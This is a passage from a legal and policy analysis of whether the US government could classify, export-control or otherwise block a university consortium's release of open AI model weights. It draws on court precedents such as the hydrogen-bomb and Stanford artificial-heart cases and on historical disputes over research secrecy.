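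Critics focused on the ban on access. Anthropic's users send questions to its computers and get answers, but they never receive the model. Mayer Brown, a law firm, cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that did not treat remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring such access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The firm also found no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule, which concerns particular countries, to restrict every foreign person.

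### Could a similar letter stop an open release?

The argument about remote access would not help the consortium, because anyone who downloads open weights receives the model itself. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, and according to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. The military-intelligence rule would also fit the consortium's case better than Anthropic's, because a Chinese intelligence service could download the consortium's weights like anyone else, while BIS would have to speculate about how that service might get around Anthropic's safeguards.

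Officials could also issue such a letter without meeting most of the tests for classification. They wouldn't need an official with original classification authority, and the universities' ownership of the weights wouldn't matter. The license requirement would formally apply only to foreign people and destinations, so the consortium could still share the weights with Americans. But it could not put them on a public website, and its foreign students might lose access to their own model. Rozenshtein warns that controls on weights could shut out some of the researchers best able to fix a dangerous model.

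The military-intelligence rule applies only to items "subject to" the export regulations, which exclude technology or software that qualifies as fundamental research. This would give the consortium a strong reply that Anthropic lacked, because Anthropic sold access to a commercial product and kept its weights private. If the consortium has planned from the start to publish and has accepted no disqualifying restrictions, the letter should not cover its weights. The law on interim controls probably does not change this, because the department imposes those controls through the same regulations.

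Officials could try to avoid the exemption by looking for a restriction in the award or by arguing that the weights are an industrial product and not a research result. They could also argue that the researchers gave up their intention to publish when they paused the release for more tests. The consortium should therefore write down that any pause is temporary and that it still intends to publish.

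The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could also change the exemption, because it comes from the bureau's own regulations. BIS could redefine fundamental research to exclude weights above some level of ability. The change could take effect quickly because, as BIS noted when it issued the January 2025 rule, export rules are exempt from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment. The consortium could object that NSDD-189 protects its work, but the officials would answer that the 2018 Act is an applicable statute. The officials would probably have the stronger argument, since Congress passed the Act to control exports of technology, most of which is unclassified.

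An official who doesn't want to rewrite the regulations may instead send universities a letter and hope that they obey. This might well work, since Anthropic complied within hours although its lawyers had plausible objections, and a university that depends on federal grants has even more reason to be cautious. But the letter has to arrive before the release, because developers lose control of the weights at that point, as Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

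### Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed a gentler order, Executive Order 14409. It asks companies to let the government examine powerful new models for 30 days before they go to other trusted partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Classified tests of cyberattack and defense abilities determine which models the order covers. The President left the details to a later framework.

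The order is voluntary and expressly does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause covers publication and release as well as development, so an agency could not cite the order as authority to make the consortium wait for permission. The agency also could not use the order to invoke the directive's exception for statutes, because an executive order is not a statute.

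Some critics doubt that the review is really voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic works as a threat to other developers. Two weeks after that action, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and had to wait until July for approval of a broad launch. A federally funded university could also find such a request hard to refuse, because officials may be able to punish it for refusing.

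It is uncertain whether the review now covers open models. In early August, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told AI companies that open-weight models were exempt, but that the administration was considering whether to include them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argued against the exemption on the grounds that ordinary use of open models, like that of closed ones, carries foreseeable risks. The administration has not published the framework, and in October Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covers.

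The consortium could ask its program officer whether its model is covered, or offer the government an early look anyway. The question may come up soon, because the same executive order tells agencies to find grant money for research on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities. Some of that money could pay for university models with the skills the review is supposed to screen for.

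## Whether a court would uphold the order

If an official classifies the consortium's weights, the universities might sue on three grounds. They could claim that the agency broke NSDD-189, that the government has taken their property without paying for it, or that the order violates the First Amendment as a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before publication. The property claim would probably bring money but leave the weights secret, so researchers who want to publish would care most about the free speech claim.

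### The directive as evidence

A claim based only on the directive would probably fail, because the directive gives researchers no remedy. The universities would do better to use it as evidence in a claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. Under that law, courts set aside arbitrary decisions. An agency has to give reasons that fit the facts and explain any change in its position.

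The agency should have records of the determination it made before the award and of its periodic reviews since. If they show that staff approved the release plan, found nothing wrong at two later reviews, and then reversed themselves without giving a reason, the reversal looks arbitrary. Having no records would also embarrass the agency, since it would suggest that nobody had done what the President required. But if the records include an alarming test result from the week before the reversal, the agency has its explanation, and the argument that it acted arbitrarily mostly fails.

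Even if a challenger won, the weights might not stay unclassified for long. A judge would usually send the decision back to the agency, which could classify the weights again with a better explanation. The Administrative Procedure Act also doesn't cover the President's own decisions, so an order from the President couldn't be challenged under it.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Courts start from a heavy presumption that a prior restraint is unconstitutional. In 1931 the Supreme Court recognized a narrow exception for information such as the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. Forty years later it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that classification alone did not block publication. The government had to ask the courts to enforce the secrecy.

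The government had more success in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), before the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive* about how a hydrogen bomb works. An editor asked the Department of Energy to check its technical accuracy. Officials decided that a significant part of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

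Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. He thought it could still help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources, but Warren read the experts' statements and concluded that some of the article's central ideas were not public.

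Warren then reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously harm free speech but could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, which could not. He issued the injunction on March 26, 1979. He distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers, which contained history at least three years old, and noted that the Atomic Energy Act specifically prohibited the disclosure of nuclear secrets. He added that the danger would have justified an injunction even without a statute.

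Officials relying only on an executive order would certainly quote that last remark, but it came from one trial judge in a preliminary ruling about hydrogen bombs. A model that finds software flaws could do grave damage, but defenders can repair many of those flaws, so the two possible mistakes are closer in severity. Warren's point about blind alleys applies more easily, since a capable model could save an attacker months of work. His inquiry into what was already public could help either side, depending on which models people can already download.

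The injunction lasted about six months. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the bomb's secret in a letter to a senator, and a newspaper printed it. According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc*, the government then gave up, and Morland's article appeared in November. The Seventh Circuit never decided whether Warren had been right, and its October 1 entry, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), records only a dismissal. A leaked checkpoint could end a case about weights in much the same way.

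### Stanford and the artificial heart

A dispute about medical research is closer to the consortium's situation, because it involved a university and federal money. In 1989 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute announced a five-year project on an artificial heart, with about $1.5 million for each of two institutions. The contract would let a government contracting officer block researchers from publishing preliminary results. Researchers had to give 45 days' notice, and if they challenged an objection, the officer had another 60 days to decide.

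Stanford University objected in its proposal and again when it signed the contract. The institute withdrew the contract and gave it to St. Louis University, which apparently did not object. Stanford sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia and won. In *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991), Judge Harold Greene held that the clause was a prior restraint, even though it might delay publication only temporarily, and that the First Amendment protects scientific expression as it does political speech.

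The government conceded that it could not impose such a rule on scientists it did not fund, so Greene had to decide whether funding them changed that. The Supreme Court had just ruled, in *Rust v. Sullivan*, that the government could stop staff at federally funded family planning projects from discussing abortion with patients. Greene saw two differences. First, clinic staff could still discuss abortion outside the funded project, but Stanford's researchers could not discuss their preliminary results anywhere without permission. Second, the Supreme Court had said the government may not attach vague conditions to money for universities. The heart contract covered findings that "could create erroneous conclusions" or have adverse effects on the agency, and Greene thought no careful researcher could know what that included. He ordered the government to award Stanford the contract without the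 clause.

Judge Greene's reasoning would help the consortium against an award that let officials hold back any "dangerous" weights. A clause that named a test and a score would be less vague, though it might still restrict the researchers wherever they spoke. Other judges do not have to follow Greene, and he was not weighing a threat to national security.

Stanford had also argued that no statute authorized the clause. Greene answered, in a footnote that helps agencies, that the institute's broad power to make contracts was enough. An agency might therefore argue that its own contracting power is an "applicable" statute under NSDD-189. That argument is too broad, because agencies that fund research generally have such a power, and the directive's ban on restricting unclassified work would then rarely apply.

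### Terms in the award and orders that come later

When a restriction is part of the award, the government can argue that it offered money on certain terms and that the university was free to decline. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2003) reported that many universities had policies against letting a sponsor veto publication, and that some had turned down research money for that reason.

The researchers never agreed to an order issued in the eighteenth month of the award, so the government can't defend it as one of the award's terms. It has to justify the restraint by the danger of publishing the weights. Officials would still point out that taxpayers had paid for the model, and they might cite a sentence in the award reminding the universities that the government can classify results. That sentence makes the order less surprising, but a university doesn't consent to a later order by reading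 it.

The consortium's conduct before signing could also matter. Stanford made its signature conditional on resolving its objection. If the consortium instead accepts a permission clause without complaint, spends the money and sues only when an official uses the clause, its case will be harder to win.

### From source code to weights

A file of weights is less obviously speech than Morland's article or the findings Stanford's researchers wanted to discuss. The nearest precedents for weights concern software.

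In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but export rules required him to get a license first. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel sided with him two to one. The majority regarded the rules as a licensing system for publications, and found that cryptographers use source code, which people can read, to express scientific ideas. It took no position on object code, which computers run.

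The court withdrew the opinion later that year so a larger panel could rehear the case. The government settled before the rehearing and let Bernstein post his code, according to Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). The opinion therefore has no legal force, although other judges and many programmers still cite it.

Other appeals courts disagreed about how far the protection goes. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit extended it to source code in general. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that even object code can be speech when one programmer shares it with another, but it upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

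The newest appellate ruling, the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), is less favorable to programmers. The case concerned computer files for making guns on a 3D printer. The court held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Anyone who wants protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. Judges then consider the code's technical form, who is sending it to whom, how people use it, and what, if anything, it communicates. Defense Distributed, which publishes the gun files, lost because it said too little about them in its complaint for the court to apply this test.

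In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that it had created a split among the appeals courts. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25 (U.S. Supreme Court, docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026), and the justices have not yet said whether they will hear the case. For now, a university that sues over weights should describe in detail how scientists use them.

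### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

Rozenshtein thinks that weights fall well outside the First Amendment. Even an expert can't tell what the billions of numbers mean by reading them, and people mainly use them to make a computer run the model. Researchers can learn from weights, but he does not think that this makes them speech. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand it to someone, but that does not turn the lock into speech.

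Rozenshtein allows for some exceptions. A ban might violate the rights of people who need the weights to use a model, much as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights. Someone might also publish weights as a protest against regulation.

Mark and Scher, who are sympathetic to restrictions on dangerous AI, also expect courts to treat weights like object code and deny them First Amendment protection. They think the First Amendment probably does protect training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss.

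The case for protecting weights as speech starts from how scientists work. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a public comment warning that export controls on weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". The consortium can argue, as it would when claiming that weights are a research result, that other scientists need them to check its paper. Those scientists could also use the weights to study what the model had learned. Few people can read the numbers directly, but that isn't decisive. Hardly anyone reads the raw output of a DNA sequencer either, as Rozenshtein acknowledges, and scientists still publish it as evidence. The Second Circuit's view of object code supports this argument. The Third Circuit's test also leaves room for it, since judges have to ask who receives the code and why.

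Rozenshtein answers that even if the law protects scientific data, people mostly use weights to run models. This is a strong point against the consortium because it promised to let anyone download its model, and most people who did so would not be checking a paper. If it shared the weights only with other laboratories, the release would look much more like scientific exchange, but the project would not be as open as planned.

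No appellate ruling has settled whether the First Amendment applies to model weights, and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) still described the question as unclear in late October. The consortium has a better claim than a company releasing a chatbot, because it is publishing the results of an experiment with a paper explaining them. Under the Third Circuit's test, that might be enough for the First Amendment to apply.

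The government could still win if the First Amendment covers the weights. A court that followed the Second Circuit would ask whether the order served an important public interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and whether it restricted much more speech than it needed to. Preventing attacks on military networks is plainly an important interest. The universities would reply that the order targets content, because officials object to the text the model produces, such as instructions for breaking into a network. Courts judge restrictions on content much more strictly.

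Mark and Scher think judges could rule either way. They note that the government can sometimes pass the stricter test. In 2010 the Supreme Court let it bar a charity from teaching law and peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States.

The outcome also depends on the form of the restriction. Mark and Scher expect that a congressional licensing system for model releases would survive a court challenge if it had clear standards, prompt decisions, and access to a court, and if the government bore the burden of proof. A classification order has few of these features. Vagle argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections even though it is uncertain whether weights are speech.

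### What a narrow order leaves open

Officials who expect a lawsuit have good reason to classify only the weights. A judge might find that weights are not speech, or that the order regulates a tool. But if the order also covered the paper, the training code and the team's account of how it chose its data, it would restrict ordinary scientific writing. Mark and Scher call the classification of research a "classic prior restraint", which the government could defend only by showing direct, immediate and irreparable harm. They doubt that a court would accept speculative risks from AI as proof of such harm.

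But someone with computers and skilled staff might be able to rebuild the model from the paper, code and data. The published recipe would help them avoid blind alleys, which was Warren's worry. The effect of the narrow order therefore depends on the cost of retraining. If a training run costs tens of millions of dollars, secrecy could keep the model from most criminals for a while, but not from a foreign government. If the consortium's main discovery was a cheaper way to train, the paper might be more dangerous than the weights.

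Officials may think a delay is worthwhile. Warren did, and wrote that "time itself may be very important" in cases involving weapons of mass destruction. But a skeptical judge could ask why the government needs to suppress the weights if anyone can follow the recipe, since a restriction that barely reduces the danger is hard to justify.

Officials could also classify only the weights and a few technical details, such as the training exercises that gave the model its hacking skill. Those details would still be speech, but in 1979 the government had a stronger case because it asked the magazine to delete only certain passages. Warren saw no reason why the public needed those passages to debate nuclear policy. Scientists would have a better answer than the magazine did, because they need technical details to check a technical claim.

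### How far judges defer to officials

Judges are usually reluctant to second-guess officials about what would harm national security. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that documents classified under an executive order were exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. Congress changed the law the following year to let judges check whether officials had classified a document properly, but judges still tend to accept a detailed and plausible statement from the agency.

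People who use that act are asking for the government's files, whereas the consortium would be defending its right to publish its own. A judge should therefore require more from the government before blocking publication. Judges also have less reason to defer on questions that don't require predicting danger. For example, to decide whether the government controls the weights, a judge can read the award and hear how closely agency staff supervised the work.

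A recent dispute over AI suggests that deference has limits. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled against measures the Pentagon had taken against Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). At a hearing in July, government lawyers had argued that AI models are too enormous and opaque for the Defense Department to evaluate as it would hardware. The judge said the government's position seemed to her to conflict with the First Amendment. The case was not about classifying research, and a narrower case was still pending in Washington.

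The lawyers' argument about opacity could hurt the government in a classification case. An official has to describe the damage that disclosure would cause, which would be difficult after telling a court that nobody can properly evaluate the model.

The universities might also have to argue without seeing the evidence against them. When *The Progressive* asked Warren to lift his injunction, the government classified his written answer, and the magazine's staff could not get permission to read it, according to MTSU. A consortium could hire lawyers with security clearances, but those lawyers couldn't tell their clients everything they had read.

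### Compensation for secret weights

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay when it takes private property for public use. Universities normally own the weights produced under a grant, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. Musser (2026) argues in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that weights can be trade secrets. He thinks copyright doesn't protect them, because they are produced by a mathematical process rather than a human author.

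If a regulation removes all economically beneficial use of the property, it may automatically count as a taking, though at least one judge has thought this rule applies only to land. Otherwise, courts consider how much value the owner lost, whether the government upset reasonable expectations on which the owner had invested, and the character of the government's action.

These tests don't fit the consortium's situation well. Musser writes about laws that destroy trade secrets by forcing companies to reveal them, whereas a classification order keeps the secret but stops the owner from using it. If nobody on the team had a clearance, the universities might lose all use of the model. But, as with a patent secrecy order, they would have no lost sales to claim, and public money paid for most of the work. A company that contributed its own money in return for early commercial use would have a better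 claim.

The government could also invoke an emergency, since Musser notes that it can sometimes take property without paying in an emergency. He considers the whole area of law unpredictable because courts have decided very few cases about the taking of trade secrets.

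## What happened when governments tried to restrict research already under way

Few disputes over research secrecy reach a judgment, because the researchers or the officials usually back down first, often within months. Four well-documented cases involved a cipher device, an optics conference, two papers on bird flu and a laser process for enriching uranium. The first two came before the 1985 directive, and the last concerned private research that the directive doesn't cover. The cases are therefore better evidence of how officials and researchers behave than of what the directive allows.

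### George Davida's cipher device

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, studied cryptography with support from NSF. In October 1977 the university applied, through an affiliated foundation, for a patent on an encryption device he had invented. About six months later the Patent and Trademark Office sent him a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked for it. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982) recounts that the letter threatened a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The letter gave no reason for the order, no end date and no indication of how to appeal.

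The university's patent counsel sent a colleague a copy of the order that July. The order barred the inventor and the university from describing the device to anyone who did not already know about it. They had to warn any American they had already told. If they had told a foreigner, they had to send the government that person's name and address without mentioning the order to them. Under the same wording, a professor on the AI consortium would have to report any foreign students they had already told about the work, without mentioning the order to the students.

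The order lasted about two months. *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978) explains that applicants most often get such orders lifted by showing that the material is already too widely published to be secret. The university did not use the formal procedure. Its administrators apparently contacted the officials responsible, who reconsidered, and the patent office withdrew the order in June 1978. By then the case had drawn public protests.

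Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler they hoped to sell, and waited until October for the government to lift it. According to an NSA history quoted in *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier on Security, 2021), the agency's director, Admiral B. R. Inman, had decided to "err on the side of national security". He later told a House committee that the law was sound but the government had applied it carelessly, and that a board of senior NSA staff now had to approve each request. In its 1980 report, the committee welcomed the change but called the order on Davida unjustified, and refused to excuse it as "a well-meaning mid-level blunder".

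At the committee's hearings, a congressman asked who would decide if NSF rules required a project to publish its results and the NSA wanted them secret. A patent official answered that his office would impose a secrecy order, though it might raise an obvious objection first. NSF's commitment to openness would not have protected the grantee.

### Reviewing cryptography papers by agreement

The NSA had also tried to influence research before anyone applied for a patent. In April 1977 two of its officials visited NSF and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all work on cryptography. NSF's lawyers had already looked for such a rule and found none. NSF agreed to let the NSA comment on grant proposals, but would not accept unexplained advice to reject one.

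In 1980, the NSA objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption method. The agency thought that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and it invited both men to discuss NSA funding instead. NSF paid for the work anyway, but it required Adleman, as a condition of his award, to report any result that might need classification and delay publication for up to 60 days while the government reviewed it. If officials classified the result, he had to help them secure his notes and papers.

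Rivest's university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objected that the clause conflicted with its policy. MIT was already sending its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. After months of negotiation, the two sides agreed on different wording, and NSF made the grant in September 1981. The original clause is a precedent for an AI award with a fixed review period, but it predates the directive. An agency that used it today would have to explain why a compulsory delay was not a restriction on reporting unclassified research.

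Meanwhile the American Council on Education had brought together nine people, including mathematicians, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel, to find a general solution. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. None had sought a security clearance for the task. They proposed that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask a five-member committee for an opinion, but did not have to accept the changes.

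Davida was the only one of the nine members to vote against the plan. He argued that reviewers could not easily separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory. Wallerstein reports that by 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers, raised security concerns about two, and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get through.

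Cryptography was an easy field for voluntary review because it had a few dozen active researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and one government agency that understood the subject and used it daily. AI research is much larger, but few public projects train large models, so voluntary review of their weights could be manageable if the government had an agency that researchers trusted to run it.

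### The San Diego optics conference

At the optics symposium in San Diego in August 1982, officials tried to restrict many more researchers at once. Most of the speakers who withdrew worked for the government or had Defense Department funding, and they were about to present finished work.

The Pentagon, acting mainly as an employer and customer, told its staff and contractors not to speak. The Commerce Department relied on export law. According to Physics Today, the organizers received a telegram the night before the meeting opened, warning that some talks might break the export rules.

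Hajime Sakai, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts, was one of the speakers who had to withdraw. The government had paid for his work on atmospheric physics, and his university required its researchers to share their results openly. Ackland and Atlas reported a month later in *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear* that Defense Department officials had ordered him at the last minute not to present two papers. Sakai said that everything in them was either in the open literature or came from his team's own experiment.

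The counts of withdrawn papers differ. Ackland and Atlas gave more than 90 out of some 500, and Physics Today gave nearly 150. The Corson panel's figure, more than 150 out of 626, is the most exact and probably the most reliable. Officials removed the papers in only a few days, but in many cases the restriction did not last. By early 1983 Physics Today expected many authors to receive clearance and publish in the conference proceedings.

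The damage to trust lasted longer. A month after San Diego, two engineering societies were planning a session on military uses of optical fibers, and the director of one of them thought the chances of getting approval were "vanishingly small". The Defense Department began to write down rules that researchers had had to piece together from letters. According to the article *Militarily Critical Technologies List*, a new directive would require contracts to identify fundamental research, and scientists doing such work would only have to send the department a copy of each paper when they submitted it to a journal.

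The San Diego conference gave universities an example of what they wanted the White House to stop. When Reagan signed NSDD-189 three years later, the Los Angeles Times' *President Orders Less Secrecy on Government Research Data* called it a policy "long awaited by scientists". Under the directive, the Pentagon could not have kept Sakai's papers out of the conference without classifying them, assuming they counted as fundamental research. The Commerce Department could still have sent its telegram, because the directive leaves export law in force.

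### The bird flu papers

The next dispute was over two experiments funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) on H5N1, a bird flu virus that often kills the people it infects but does not spread easily between them. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier's at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands found mutations that let the virus pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for flu in humans. By the fall of 2011, both teams had finished their experiments and sent papers to *Nature* and *Science*.

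The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to read the papers, but it did not order anyone to keep the results secret. The board recommended that the journals publish the main findings without the details that would let someone recreate the viruses, and NIH agreed in December. The advice was not binding, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* notes, but both journals delayed publishing the papers.

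In February 2012 the researchers presented more data at a World Health Organization meeting and then revised their manuscripts. The board met again on March 29 and 30 and received a classified briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

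The majority no longer thought the papers would give an attacker much immediate help, because the mutated viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. It also thought health officials could use the mutations to recognize dangerous strains in nature, and that foreign governments might stop cooperating if the United States withheld the information. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's viruses spread through the air and seemed as lethal as the original strain. They doubted surveillance teams could make much use of the data soon.

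The members had read the same manuscript and still disagreed about what the virus could do. Evaluators of the consortium's model could disagree similarly, although they could run more tests without risking the release of a virus.

The Dutch government also demanded that Fouchier get an export license. The papers appeared in May and June 2012, according to CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research*, about half a year after the advice to withhold details. Flu researchers themselves paused experiments of this kind for a year.

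The board thought the government should have dealt with the danger long before publication. It also wanted a way to share sensitive details only with people who needed them to protect public health. No workable system existed, and the board expected creating one to raise difficult legal questions.

### What replaced the 2012 policy

The government issued a new policy on risky biology the day before the board announced its votes. *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) required agencies to review proposed and current projects, including their progress reports, that involved any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and might, for example, make them spread more easily. If agencies found a problem in an already funded project, they were to consider changing the award or, failing that, ask the university to take precautions voluntarily.

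If those measures were not enough, the agency could ask the researchers to remove details from their papers, or it could classify the work or end the funding. Under the policy, agencies would either make classification decisions "in accordance with" NSDD-189 and within their own authority, or consult another agency.

This strongly supports the broader reading of the directive's review clause. The drafters connected NSDD-189 with classifying unclassified projects that were already under way, and did not require that a project had drifted from its original plan. They also made classification a late resort, after milder precautions had failed. But the policy could not expand anyone's power to classify, so an agency would still have had to show that the government owned, produced or controlled the results.

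Later policies added to these rules, and a 2024 policy combined them. On May 5, 2025, before institutions had to follow the 2024 policy, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) dates the replacement's release to July 28, 2026, more than a year after the order.

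The new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) restricts research through its funding. Agencies may not fund work that makes a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society. An independent body must review projects that might come close to fitting that description. If a project already under way seems to fit it, the lead researcher must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. If the problem isn't recognized and reported, the researcher and the university can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life science money for up to five years.

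The 2026 policy doesn't list classification as an option. Agencies with classification authority can still classify research under the ordinary rules, but biologists are now more likely to lose their funding than to receive a classification order. The policy also directs universities to "avoid public release of information compromising national security" but doesn't specify who decides what that covers. If officials used that phrase to block an unclassified paper, the university could object that NSDD-189 permits such restrictions only through classification or a statute.

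Cutting off funding can halt research for a long time. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the US government paused 40 projects in 2025 while it worked on new rules for high-risk pathogen research, and that they were still on hold in September 2026. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long favored stricter oversight, told the article's reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict.

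These rules would not stop the consortium from training a model for biology. The policy allows purely computational research, including models that design new organisms, unless it involves a foreign country or organization of concern. The White House science office is to set up a group to watch how AI and biology develop together.

### Laser enrichment of uranium

In the fourth case, the government succeeded in restricting private research. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had been developing a process called SILEX since 1992. The process uses lasers to enrich uranium, raising the share of the type that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. In 1996, USEC, an American enrichment company, bought the rights to evaluate and develop it, according to the Federal Register notice. The process was still in development in June 2001, when the energy secretary classified parts of the work as Restricted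 Data under the Atomic Energy Act.

The owners did not plan to contest the classification, and an Energy Department official described the process as "non-adversarial", according to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001). They had commercial reasons to cooperate. Newsfile's *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology* explains that the United States and Australia signed an agreement in 2000 to help bring the technology to the American market, and that both governments then classified it. Any company that wanted to enrich uranium in the United States would need the US government's approval anyway.

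The secrecy has lasted, though a Los Alamos paper described the process "in some fresh detail", according to FAS's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*. The security officer of Global Laser Enrichment, the company now developing the process, has had to write to regulators to ask how to dispose of classified equipment (Jenny, *Request for Approval of Disposal Method of Classified Matter*). Development has continued despite the secrecy, and World Nuclear News' *GLE completes landmark laser technology demonstration* (2025) reported that the company had finished a large-scale test.

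SILEX had precedents. Secrecy News corrected its claim that SILEX was unique after the head of the Energy Department's classification office remembered another laser process. His predecessor recalled that in the early 1970s the government had also classified some of the fusion research of KMS Fusion, a private company. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission told anyone working on isotope separation to report as soon as a method worked, so that it could tell them what to keep secret.

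### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who paid | Stage of the work | Power used | Result | How long the restriction lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davida's cipher device | NSF supported the research | Patent application filed | Invention Secrecy Act | The patent office withdrew the order | About two months |
| San Diego conference | Mostly the government | Talks ready to give | Pentagon instructions and export rules | Authors withdrew more than 150 papers, many of which officials later expected to clear | Months in many cases |
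| H5N1 papers | NIH | Papers submitted to journals | Nonbinding advice | The board changed its mind and the journals published | About half a year |
| SILEX | Private companies | In development for about nine years | Atomic Energy Act | The owners accepted secrecy | Since 2001 |

Secrecy may hold when a statute applies and few people have the information. SILEX and some old cryptographic inventions fit that pattern. By 1980 the NSA had cut its secrecy orders to seven, after dropping 62 in a single year. Six of the seven covered inventions from the 1930s, including work by William Friedman, the army's leading codebreaker.

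Davida's case fits less well, because the order lasted only about two months even though the government had a statute and the university never argued in a formal appeal that the details had already spread. The owners' attitude explains more. Friedman worked for the government, and SILEX's owners needed its help to build a business, while Davida and his university had no reason to want secrecy. The consortium would be in Davida's position, and it would probably have colleagues at several universities ready to complain to Congress.

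The evidence that secrecy fails once results have circulated is also mixed. A journal editor told the cryptography study group that the NSA had classified a paper by Friedman after people around the world had been reading it for 30 years. The Library of Congress microfilmed it in 1974, and readers could consult the copy there. The hydrogen bomb case ended when a newspaper printed the secret. But the biosecurity board reversed its advice on the flu papers because it had new data and had changed its view of the danger, not because the papers had leaked.

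Officials in San Diego and at NIH got quick results with little or no legal compulsion. Speakers withdrew because they worked for the Pentagon or depended on it, and the journals waited because respected scientists had asked them to. An agency worried about the consortium's weights might therefore get a delay of several months by asking, especially if it can show the researchers an alarming test result, but it would have a harder time keeping the weights secret for years.

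Four cases are too few for firm conclusions, and they are probably skewed toward failures. Quiet successes may be much more common than the public record suggests, because researchers who agree to secrecy leave little for historians to find, while a professor's protest can end up in a congressional report. The SILEX decision became public because a 1998 rule required the Energy Department to announce such decisions. The earlier laser case came to light only because an official happened to remember it. No agency in the four cases classified a university's grant-funded results under the executive order on classification, the method NSDD-189 prescribes.

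Model weights also differ from most of what officials tried to restrict. Editors can cut a sensitive paragraph from a flu paper and still publish the finding, but officials would have to withhold a whole file of weights. A mistaken release of weights could also do harm much sooner than a bird flu paper, which readers need a laboratory, materials and considerable skill to use.

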